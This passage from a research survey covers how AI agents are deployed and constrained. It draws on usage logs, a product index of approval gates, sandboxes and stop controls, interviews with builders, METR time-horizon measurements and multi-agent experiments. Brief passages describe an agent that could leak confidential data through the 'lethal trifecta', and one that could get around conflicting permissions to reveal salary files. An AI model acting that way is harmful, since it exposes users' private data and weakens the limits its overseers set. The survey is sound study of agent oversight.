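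The records also omit most remote servers and the ready-made connectors that people add to chatbots, so they probably miss many personal and office users. Stein compared the records with use counts from Smithery, a registry that includes remote servers, and found that IT tools made up about 80% of use there, versus 90% of downloads.

### Personal agents in the browser

Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, provides a more direct record of personal use. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), Yang, Yonack and colleagues classified the agentic queries of 100,000 randomly chosen users from 9 July to 22 October 2025. They counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in an outside application, which excluded ordinary web searches.

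Personal use accounted for 55% of these queries, professional use for 30% and education for 16%. By topic, 36% concerned productivity, 21% learning, 16% media and 10% shopping. Help with course exercises was the most common task, at 9%. The ten most common tasks included finding and comparing products but not buying them. Many users, then, used personal agents more for research and learning than for making purchases.

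Even so, email was the most common setting for personal queries and made up 11% of all agentic queries. A very common use therefore involves two parts of the "lethal trifecta", which supports the prediction that personal agents need limits on what they send out. But the labels show only the general task, not what the agent sent or to whom.

The classifier also makes errors. On 1,000 queries with checked labels, it got the topic right 89% of the time and the personal, professional or educational context right 83%, so small differences between the contexts mean little. Early adopters have a large influence on the results, because people with access from the first day were 4% of Comet's users but made 19% of its agentic queries. Perplexity opened Comet to university students in September, which may have increased the educational share.

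Yang and colleagues excluded business customers and the rare queries that triggered more than one call to the browser agent or an outside application, so the study is a poor guide to enterprise agents or to jobs that combine several services, such as booking every part of a family trip.

### How use divides between the categories

Estimates of how much agents do in each field vary widely. Stein compared the census with six earlier sets of usage data, sorted by US occupational group. Three of these come mainly from chatbots (Bing Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude.ai). OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies.

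| Source, and what it counts | Computing and mathematics | Office and administration | Science, including social science | Arts, design and entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot, conversations | 6.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| ChatGPT, usage | 36.6% | 7.9% | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Claude.ai, conversations | 36.0% | 8.3% | 5.8% | 10.6% |
| OpenRouter, tokens | 58.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 21.5% |
| Claude API, usage | 51.7% | 15.1% | 4.6% | 6.3% |
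| Comet, queries | 30.4% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Public MCP tools, downloads | 92.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The figures for arts and design range from 0.3% to 21.5%, largely because the sources count different things. OpenRouter's figure includes 17 percentage points of role-play, in which people chat with a model playing a character; without it, the share would be 4.5%. Comet's figure is the share of all queries that come from people who work in the arts, so it would include a designer's grocery order but not a chemist's request for help with a home video. Yang and colleagues found that 39% of queries from arts and design workers were about productivity, which could include editing a poster or sorting email.

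The share of office work varies with each product's customers. It is highest on the Claude API, where businesses can build Claude into their own processes, and very low among MCP downloads, which mostly reflect what developers install. Bing Copilot's numbers are spread more evenly across occupations because a general activity can count towards several of them.

Usage is very different in a product made for office work. The Decoder reported on Anthropic's analysis of 1.2 million sessions of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office tasks, from more than 600,000 organisations in May 2026. About half the sessions involved business operations or text-based work, and a small share involved software, since developers tend to use Claude Code. *What Do People Use Claude Cowork For?*, from the marketing site Xponent21, puts business operations at 33.4%, content creation at 16.4% and software development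 at 8.7%.

Science looks more stable, at 4% to 8% everywhere except among MCP downloads. However, some scientific work is hard to recognise from the tools involved. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) covers workshops for biocurators, who organise research findings in biological databases. Their agents made 5,816 tool calls in 153 recorded sessions. Of these, 47% were shell commands, some of which fetched papers from the PubMed database, and 13% looked up standard biological terms. A classification based only on the most-used tool would put these agents under computing.

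The occupational groups provide no information about personal or infrastructure agents, because planning a family holiday isn't an occupation and restoring a web service is grouped with ordinary programming under computing. Overall averages are also of little use for the smaller categories. If scientific agents made 2% of the calls in Anthropic's sample and all ran without human involvement, they would lower the overall rate of human involvement by only about 1.5 percentage points.

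### Longer jobs and parallel agents

In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds in late 2025 and early 2026. The longest turns, measured at the 99.9th percentile, nearly doubled between October and January, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. These durations aren't directly comparable with the nearly five-hour time horizon that the testing organisation METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, because METR measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. In one practitioner survey that Stein cites, 68% of respondents typically let their agents take no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

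People have since given agents larger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users in the sample made at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. The estimates were based on the requests, so they show what users asked for, not what Codex completed. They also measure planning depth imperfectly, since a day's work can consist of many small, independent changes.

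Perplexity's data provide better evidence of depth. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared sessions that began with nearly identical requests to Perplexity's search product and to its agent, Computer. Computer worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, and the search product for 33 seconds. Users also gave Computer more requests that combined interdependent tasks.

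OpenAI and Perplexity supplied data on their own products for these studies, and outsiders have few ways to check the results. Anthropic acknowledges that a few laboratories hold most data on real use, and that their published analyses often address the laboratories' own questions. It has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage.

In the Codex data for the week before 11 June 2026, 64% of individual users and 67% of business users never ran two agents at the same time. Among OpenAI's own staff, who have unlimited use and plenty of help from colleagues, only 11% kept to one agent at a time, and 29% ran five or more at once at some point. Users who run several agents may divide the work and combine the results themselves, so these figures don't measure coordination between agents. Delegation from one agent to another was rare in *AgentLogs*,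 where delegation, planning, memory and browser use together made up less than 3% of tool calls.

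## Product documents, surveys and interviews: how builders limit their agents

Usage logs record what agents did but rarely show which limits the builders set. A refund agent may never have paid more than €100 because its payment tool blocks larger sums, or because no customer has asked for more. Product documents and interviews with builders help tell these cases apart.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used products as they stood on 31 December 2025, with 45 fields for each on matters such as memory, approval and safety testing. The researchers relied on public documents and did not test how the agents behaved. They asked the developers for corrections but received substantive comments on only four products. The Index is therefore good evidence of what companies disclose but weaker evidence of what their agents do.

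### Chat, browser and enterprise products

Twelve of the products are chat applications with tools, including Claude Code, which is in this group because it can do general work through code. Five are browser agents, and thirteen are enterprise platforms on which companies build automated workflows. Guardrails, in the last row below, are checks and limits meant to prevent harmful actions.

| | Chat | Browser | Enterprise |
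|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | L1–L3 in ordinary chat, higher in some modes | L4–L5 | L1–L2 during design, often L3–L5 once running |
| Action space | Varies; coding tools edit files and run commands | Clicking, typing and moving between web pages | Mostly updates to business records |
| Approval gates | Coding tools ask before file edits and commands | Usually only before high-risk steps, such as logins and payments | The customer sets them |
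| Stopping | Claude Code users can stop it at any time | Difficult during a task in two products | Sometimes only by stopping every agent |
| Sandboxing | Mainly in coding tools | In some products | Little public information |
| Responsibility for guardrails | Mostly the developer | Mostly the developer | Mostly the customer |

Browser agents are highly autonomous and can click on anything a web page offers, so their developers cannot list every action in advance. The documents for four products describe recognisable moments, such as a login or a payment, when the agent stops for the user. Perplexity's Comet has fewer of these stops and, once a user has sent a request, carries on without the approval that ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's chat-based agent, requires for steps such as checkout.

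Gates on payments protect the user's money, which is part of what theory predicts personal agents need. They protect private data less. If a family is already logged in to its mailbox, an agent could email the passport scans without reaching a login page or a checkout.

The chat products are harder to rate because one text box can start very different kinds of work. An ordinary question keeps the product at L1, while a long research task can raise it to between L3 and L5. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not realise when a request will lead to real actions. ChatGPT Agent limits possible damage by working on a hosted virtual computer whose terminal has restricted network access.

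Coding tools rely more on approval. By default, Claude Code can read files but asks for approval before it changes one or runs a command. Users can also turn on a sandbox that confines its changes to the folder where it started and restricts its network access. Claude Code then asks less often, because these enforced limits replace some of the approvals.

The documents for 20 of the 30 products describe a way to pause or stop the agent. Four products that can act autonomously have no documented stop control, and three of those are enterprise platforms: HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, a customer can stop one agent only by stopping all of them or withdrawing the whole deployment. A retailer that found a fault in its refund agent might have to interrupt its delivery and billing agents too.

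### Low autonomy in design, high autonomy in operation

An enterprise platform can have both a low and a high autonomy level because people use it in two stages. During design, an employee chooses what starts the workflow, which steps follow, and which tools the agent may use. A refund workflow might start when an email arrives, then look up the order, check it against the shop's policy and issue a payment. Eight of the thirteen platforms offer AI help with design, but the employee makes the decisions, so the agent is at L1 or L2 at this stage.

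Once the employee switches the workflow on, each new email starts it automatically. Staufer and colleagues identify six products whose agents can run this way with no human involved during the task, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and OpenAI's AgentKit. These agents often operate between L3 and L5. However, the levels describe the most capable agent a customer could readily configure, so a typical agent may have less freedom.

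Under this arrangement, people set the rules for all refunds instead of judging each one. This saves a great deal of work, but a design mistake recurs in every case it affects. An employee who misreads the refund policy while building the workflow could cause hundreds of wrong payments. Tests before launch and a readable audit trail therefore matter more than they would if someone approved each refund. Public documents for many of the enterprise products don't make clear whether customers can monitor individual runs.

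HubSpot Breeze, which companies use to automate sales and service work, illustrates the split. A customer fills in a template, and actions require approval by default. If the customer changes that setting, agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. Breeze mostly acts on a company's own databases and tools, which limits the harm it can do outside the company. Staufer and colleagues call this a natural sandbox, but it does not protect the company's own records.

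HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use an agent, and those customers have no way to inspect the model inside it. Many enterprise platforms offer guardrails as optional modules, so a customer who doesn't know which ones are needed may leave them off. Product documents for seven platforms describe such options but no sandboxing or other containment.

### Missing safety information

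The Index has eight safety fields for each product: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks assessed, internal test results, outside testing, benchmark scores, schemes for reporting vulnerabilities, and known incidents. Across all products, 135 of the 240 fields (56%) have no public information. The share is highest for enterprise products (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%).

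The field for known incidents may be empty because none has come to light, not because the company withheld something. Staufer and colleagues found incidents or reported security concerns for eight products, so this field could account for at most 22 of the gaps. At least 54% of the other fields would still be empty. A company may also have safeguards it does not describe publicly, especially if it shares the details only with paying customers.

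The missing safety evaluations are more serious. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 products have what its researchers consider frontier levels of autonomy, but developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers may rely on tests of the underlying model, but those tests do not cover the tools and permissions that the product adds. Enterprise companies tend to offer security certificates instead, which can show that a company protects its data properly but not that its agent makes sound decisions.

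The Index covers only general-purpose products and excludes tools made for a single field, such as legal analysis, so it offers little evidence about specialised scientific, infrastructure or creative agents. One finding relevant to creative work is that only three of the 30 products support watermarks or similar provenance marks on the media they generate. A studio using a general-purpose agent might have to add its own record of where each image came from.

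### How many companies use agents

Interest in these platforms has grown quickly among large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% a year earlier. The share for smaller organisations hardly changed, at 22%.

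Even so, few respondents reported scaling agents in any one function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives McKinsey's figures for all respondents as 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The survey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps autonomously. It relied on employees' own judgement of what counts as "scaling", and it did not measure how much freedom the agents have. Interviews with builders are more useful for learning about that.

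### What builders allow in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Survey respondents described 86 systems that were in production or pilot use. Of the deployed systems, 68% take at most ten steps, meaning individual actions, before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five.

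Only 60 respondents answered that question, so sampling error alone could move the 68% by about 12 percentage points either way. Pan and colleagues also recruited respondents through professional networks, an online course and events for agent developers, rather than at random. The figure describes practice among engaged builders in 2025 reasonably well, but it is a poor estimate for all companies.

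These short limits are compatible with the high autonomy levels in the Index because Staufer and colleagues rated what an enterprise platform permits, whereas Pan and colleagues asked what builders had chosen. A retailer may have an employee approve every batch of refunds even if the platform lets the refund agent run unattended all night.

The interviews support the same conclusion. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent follows a workflow that people laid out in advance. It can decide how to complete a subtask but not the overall sequence. Some of these workflows have more than 20 subtasks. Long jobs therefore do not always require an agent that plans well, because the builders may have done most of the planning.

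Most teams also put their agents where somebody can catch mistakes. About 52% of the deployed systems mainly serve the organisation's own employees, and 40% serve outside customers. Several teams began with internal users because errors did less harm there and colleagues could step in. Waiting for a person is often acceptable, since 66% of the systems may take minutes or longer to respond.

### Insurance, customer service, science and site reliability

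One agent described in the interviews helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. It checks the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, always in that order. A second model scores its confidence in each result. Experts review the low-scoring results and a random sample of the high-scoring ones, so they can catch some errors that both models missed. They cannot rely on quick feedback from the insurer, because a mistake may show up only later as a financial loss or a delay for the patient.

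Customer service agents have less time for such checks. Two teams build voice agents, which have to keep up with human conversation, so requiring approval before every reply would be impractical. Builders of agents that deal with outsiders more often restrict the workflow itself by selecting the documents the agent may search, fixing the order of its actions, and requiring approval only at critical points. In another case, the agent helps sales staff with customer care, so its work reaches the customer only through an employee.

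The three scientific cases cover biomedical workflows, the safety and regulation of materials, and exploring chemical data. The teams combine general models with specialised ones, such as chemistry models. In the biomedical and materials cases, errors became more common as tasks grew more complex, and people often had to verify the results. This supports the prediction that scientific agents need a check independent of the model, though a person's review is a weaker check than a laboratory measurement. The cases are more like screening electrolytes by computer than controlling a laboratory instrument.

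Site reliability engineers keep online services running, so their agents belong to the infrastructure category. One such agent diagnoses incidents with read-only access to the live system. It writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and an engineer decides what to do. The team has also built a wrapper, a layer of functions between the agent and the production tools. The agent can call only those functions and cannot see how the tools behind them work. A wrapper might let an agent request the error rate of a failed web service without letting it restart the servers.

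The agent here makes no changes at all, which is stricter than the theory predicts. Human approval should matter less during an outage if changes are small and reversible. Another team also has engineers carry out its agent's recommendations. The builders may have doubted that they could undo every change quickly, or may not have trusted the models of the time. The cases support strict limits on infrastructure agents, but they don't show that staged changes and rollback can replace an engineer.

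Only one of the 20 agents could explore freely. It moves code to newer versions of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. It works in a sandbox that mirrors the real environment, and its changes go into use only after automatic tests. The team can give it this freedom because the tests are quick and a failed attempt harms nothing.

An enterprise agent for cloud engineers and business staff inherits its users' permissions, in line with IMDA's rule of thumb on delegated authority. The team found the rule hard to enforce because tools and documents sometimes have conflicting permissions that the agent can get around. For example, an employee might not be allowed to open a salary file that the agent's search tool has indexed. The agent could reveal the salaries unless the search tool also checks the employee's permissions.

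Six of the interviewed teams used read-only access as a security measure, and three used sandboxed or simulated environments. Read-only access prevents unwanted changes but not leaks. Among the surveyed systems for which respondents described data handling, 69% retrieved confidential data. A read-only agent that retrieves confidential data, reads outside text and can send messages still has all three parts of the "lethal trifecta". Pan and colleagues found that the interviewed teams prioritized correctness over security, which is easier to justify for an internal tool than for one that accepts input from strangers.

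Creative agents hardly appear in the survey. Film and television, advertising, and entertainment and gaming each came up only once among the deployed systems. Including prototypes added more creative and scientific tools, many of which were not yet deployed. Nearly all deployed agents accept text, while fewer handle images or video. Builders told interviewers they start with text because its results are easier to check, which may partly explain why the sample has so few creative agents.

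### What users and workers want

Builders' limits are useful only if the people in charge understand them. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) compared the marketing of agents with the experience of new users. They reviewed 102 products and found that these were marketed for three main uses: operating other software, creating things such as slides and websites, and providing research or advice. They then watched 31 people try simple examples of these uses with OpenAI's Operator and with Manus, another general-purpose agent. None had used an agent before, though most used chatbots frequently.

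Each participant attempted two tasks from a set of three: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Most completed them reasonably well, but 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error. Operator sometimes froze without showing an error message when a website blocked it. Some participants did not notice that it had failed, and others blamed themselves.

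Participants wanted more control while the agent was working. One said, "I'd like a pause button if it's going off the rails." Others asked for a stop button or a way to edit slides directly. Both products let users take over the agent's computer, but participants did not always understand why they should. When Operator prompted one participant to take over and sign in to Google Slides, the participant thought it was handing back the whole job. Such a request can fail even when the software works, because the user does not know what the agent needs.

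Several participants were reluctant to trust the agents with passwords or personal decisions. Many wanted to choose their own flights, because their preferences about stops, departure times and frequent-flyer miles were hard to put into words. One complained that the agent had not asked what kind of hotel room they wanted. These responses suggest that a travel assistant should ask about preferences before it searches and ask for consent before it pays.

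The slide task gives some evidence on creative work. Some participants wanted to shape each slide, while others were happy to let the agent decide. One found that Manus produced a whole deck quickly but struggled to remove a single block of text. Another asked for a talk about bats and got mostly photographs, with too little text for someone who knew little about the subject. Being able to revise a draft mattered to these users at least as much as approving the finished work.

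Some participants preferred to see only the final result, while others wanted regular updates. Both groups had trouble finding the important points in long activity logs, so more detail may weaken supervision if it hides an action that needs attention.

Satisfaction did not reliably reflect these problems. On a 100-point usability scale, participants gave Operator an average of 88.8 for holiday planning and 69.8 for slides. Manus averaged 78.0 for holiday planning and 90.6 for slides. Only 9 to 13 people rated each combination of agent and task, so the differences are uncertain. The novelty of the agents may also have raised the scores.

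*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed US workers about which tasks they would hand over in their own jobs, a question *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* does not answer. For 46.1% of tasks, respondents were positive about automation by AI agents, even after considering job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. They most wanted to hand over repetitive, low-value tasks. The study also introduces a five-level scale, H1 to H5, for how much human involvement a task requires.

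These respondents might gladly delegate refunds that follow a clear rule, but probably not the design of a film character. A worker who wants an agent to do a task may still want to check the result, so the 46.1% does not measure support for full autonomy. It also does not measure what customers think of the agents that serve them.

### Whether short limits will last

Pan and colleagues suggest that frequent human checks may remain a deliberate design principle. Most of the teams they interviewed worked in fields where automatic tests cannot determine whether an answer is right, and they wanted experts to remain responsible for the answers. Their agents could save a great deal of time even when they took only a few steps between checks. If Pan and colleagues are right, better models will do more within each step, but people will still check the work.

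The short limits may instead have been a response to the models of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which teams named in the interviews. Builders said they set limits because problems were complex, agents' plans were unpredictable and long runs were slow. Newer models could ease all three difficulties. If accumulated errors were the only concern, halving the error rate per step would allow roughly twice as many steps.

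Some newer evidence favours this second reading, at least for software. Many more Codex users were requesting day-long jobs by May 2026, and Anthropic's usage figures show less human involvement in harder tasks. Neither result directly measures the number of steps between checks. McKinsey's survey found wider use of agents in large organisations, but companies could be adding agents with the same short limits.

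Pan and colleagues found higher limits among prototypes, and they think builders reduce autonomy as they move a system into production. But they surveyed different systems and did not follow the same ones over time, so it is also possible that prototypes with high limits fail and never reach production. In either case, more freedom in research is weak evidence that companies will soon allow it in daily work.

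Builders will not loosen these limits as soon as models improve, because they first need to know that errors have become rarer. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known answers) for comparing an old model with a new one. Slow feedback, such as an insurer's, makes the comparison even harder. A new model can also break a workflow tuned to the old one, and at least one team kept an older model running for this reason.

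The ten-step figure is therefore probably most out of date for coding agents, whose work can be tested quickly, and least out of date for work such as insurance approvals. Limits on access are more likely to last. An employee who may not see salaries should not be able to see them through an agent, however accurate the model is. The read-only rule for site reliability agents is less certain to last, because it may have reflected doubts about the models as well as the danger of live changes. If builders now let those agents make repairs, with staged changes and rollback instead of an engineer's approval, that would be good evidence that the rule was temporary.

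## Experiments comparing planning, memory and coordination across tasks

Companies limit their agents for reasons including cost, caution and doubts about the model, so those limits don't show how much planning or coordination an agent can handle. Experiments that keep the agents the same and vary the tasks can show this more clearly.

### How long a task an agent can finish

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, now the best-known measure of how much an agent can do alone. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and test an agent on the same tasks. The agent's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that researchers expect the agent to complete half the time. For OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, it was around 110 minutes.

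The horizon comes from a curve fitted to the results, which has this general form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is measured in the time people take, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

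An agent's horizon is much shorter when measured at a higher success rate. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of 14.5 hours but an 80% horizon of about an hour. Part of the gap comes from the choice of fitted curve. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives reduce the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Applying both adjustments in full would still leave a 50% horizon of 9.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.1 hours.

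A steady rate of mistakes would produce a smaller gap. Under the error-accumulation formula, an agent with a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4.7 hours. The rest of the difference probably arises because an agent can do some tasks reliably but not others that take people just as long. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A retailer could therefore gain more from learning which refunds its agent gets wrong, and sending those to staff, than from knowing its average success rate.

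Published horizons are little help to someone who needs an agent to be right 99% of the time. Extending the February curve for Claude Opus 4.6 would put its 99% horizon at about nine seconds, but this is not a measurement. METR does not report 99% horizons because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Estimates of the longest horizons are also uncertain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that after METR corrected its method in March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left that could show where it would fail. METR later marked all values above 16 hours as unreliable.

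In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The figure is rounded and second-hand, but it suggests that, on suitable tasks, the newest models can go well beyond the ten-step limits builders described in 2025.

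### Beyond software

The restriction to "suitable" tasks is important because most of METR's original tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score the result. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists further differences from ordinary work that METR acknowledged. The tasks involve no other agents and seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. An agent can try one repair, see it fail and try another, whereas on a live web service the first attempt might delete the data needed for the second.

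METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared time horizons in software with those in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons in the other fields grew at similar exponential rates but differed greatly in length, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Progress in software is therefore some evidence of progress elsewhere, but a software horizon cannot be converted into one for planning a family trip.

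Agents have particular trouble with work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from the November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Two tasks are a small sample, but the first resembles part of a scientist's job. Choosing which family of electrolytes deserves a month of work may be much harder for an agent than running the simulations.

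OpenAI's records of its own research staff show agents succeeding less often than METR's horizons would suggest. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring model training, but only 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. Both jobs are close to infrastructure work, so a single figure for planning ability would be misleading even within one category.

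In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. Naam reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. This is a good reason not to use a benchmark horizon as a real agent's permitted planning depth. It is weaker evidence that ability itself is growing slowly, because OpenAI warns that its staff may change which tasks they delegate as the models improve. If they delegate harder tasks, the success rate can stay flat while the agents get better.

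Models can also fail short tasks for reasons that have little to do with planning. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. GPT-5.2, the best model available in December 2025, failed about 40% of them.

Some of the weaker models failed at planning. When asked who had ordered a recalled motherboard, two of them searched the orders using the product's name instead of first looking up the ID number that the system required. The stronger models usually got such sequences right but failed to infer what customers meant. For example, GPT-5 found a message from a parent who wanted a refund because a child had bought something without permission. The parent mentioned that the package had arrived, but GPT-5 did not identify the request as a return.

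These were 2025 models, and newer ones probably fail less often. But a refund takes so few steps that a longer time horizon may not help much. The retailer needs tests that use its own customers' messages, including vague and badly worded ones.

### One agent or several

Builders sometimes divide a job among several agents to overcome the limits of a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested when this works in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They combined nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five arrangements of agents and six sets of tasks. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations.

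The simplest arrangement was a single agent. In "independent" teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. "Centralised" teams had a supervisor that divided the work and checked the results. In "decentralised" teams, the agents debated until they agreed. "Hybrid" teams had a supervisor but also let the agents message one another. All the agents had the same tools and instructions, and each arrangement could use the same total amount of computing.

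The table gives average success rates for three of the arrangements.

| Task set | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Planning how to make objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
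| Command-line work, such as system administration | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Decentralised teams were the best arrangement for web searches (35%) and office tasks (66%), but they beat a single agent by only about three percentage points. Averaged over all tasks and arrangements, teams did almost exactly as well as single agents.

The financial tasks can easily be divided among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the companies' official filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these one after another and often runs out of budget before it has looked at enough. In Minecraft, each move changes which moves are possible next. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to checking the materials,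 which every agent could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If so, teams will become less useful as models improve. But the evidence for this threshold is weaker than the exact number implies. The threshold comes from a statistical interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents, which they call only "directional" after accounting for having just six sets of tasks. The office tasks are also an exception, since decentralised teams did better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

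The predictive model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, which is a good result for new combinations of models and familiar kinds of work. It was much less reliable at predicting success rates on a set of tasks it had not seen, so a film studio could not use it to decide how many agents to employ.

### The cost of a team

Teams spend much of their effort on communication. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, compared with 27.7 for a centralised team and 44.3 for a hybrid one. With a fixed budget, each message leaves fewer tokens for the task. Kim and colleagues allowed an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, so a company willing to pay for more might get better results from a team.

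A theoretical argument also favours the single agent when budgets are equal. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), it rests on a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let *X* be the original evidence, *M* a message about it, and *Y* an answer based only on the message. Then

*I*(*X*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The answer cannot contain more information about the evidence than the message did. If one agent summarises an electrolyte paper and leaves out the temperature, a second agent that sees only the summary cannot recover it. The experiments agreed with this. On questions that require combining several facts, single agents matched or beat teams that used the same number of reasoning tokens.

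The inequality matters less when the second agent can read the paper too. It also doesn't rule out gains from having agents try different approaches, which seems to have helped with financial analysis.

Anthropic has reported that its multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, a figure that Kim and colleagues also cite. A single agent also uses more tokens than a chat, so only part of that increase comes from using several agents. The extra cost may be justified for a difficult research question but is hard to justify for handling a €40 refund.

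The best size for a team is also unclear. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, although the total kept rising as teams grew. Tokens per agent measure cost, not the quality of the application. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams of a weaker Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved as they grew to seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best with fewer agents.

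Most of the controlled evidence comes from models released in 2025 or before. Kim and colleagues report that the same arrangements worked best with newer models outside their main experiment. The difference between divisible and sequential work is therefore more likely to last than any exact percentage.

### How errors spread through a team

Agents can fail as a team even when each could do its own part. Cemri and colleagues classified failures into 14 types in three groups, and Kim and colleagues adapted this classification. Some failures come from the specification, for example when a supervisor gives an agent an incomplete task description. Others come from misalignment between agents, as when one misreads another's message. The rest are verification failures, in which the result isn't checked properly.

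Kim and colleagues estimated how much each arrangement amplified errors, with a single agent as 1. The factor was 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid, 7.8 for decentralised and 17.2 for independent teams. These factors are estimates of the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

The 17.2 figure is puzzling even as a measure of wasted work, because the same study records no coordination failures for independent teams, whose members never communicate. The study's design also put those teams at a disadvantage by joining their answers without comparing them, whereas a real system would probably take a vote or ask a person to choose. The results strongly support checking separate answers before combining them, but they are weak evidence against working separately.

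Supervisors helped most in preventing omissions. Single agents failed to use information they had already established in about 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. Supervisors were less effective against calculation errors, which hybrid teams made slightly more often than single agents. Coordination failures affected 12.4% of hybrid teams' work, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams. Adding channels between agents can therefore undo some of the benefit of a supervisor.

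An exact rule in the payment tool can check a refund amount with fewer resources than a supervisor would need. A supervisor is more useful for judgements that no rule covers, such as whether two agents' readings of an electrolyte paper contradict each other.

### Working, episodic and long-term memory

An agent's working memory is the text available to its model during the current job, including the request, earlier actions and tool results. Long-term memory is what the system saves elsewhere and can retrieve in another session. It includes episodic memory, which records particular events, such as a stay at a hotel the family disliked last summer. Long-term memory also holds general facts, such as one child's nut allergy.

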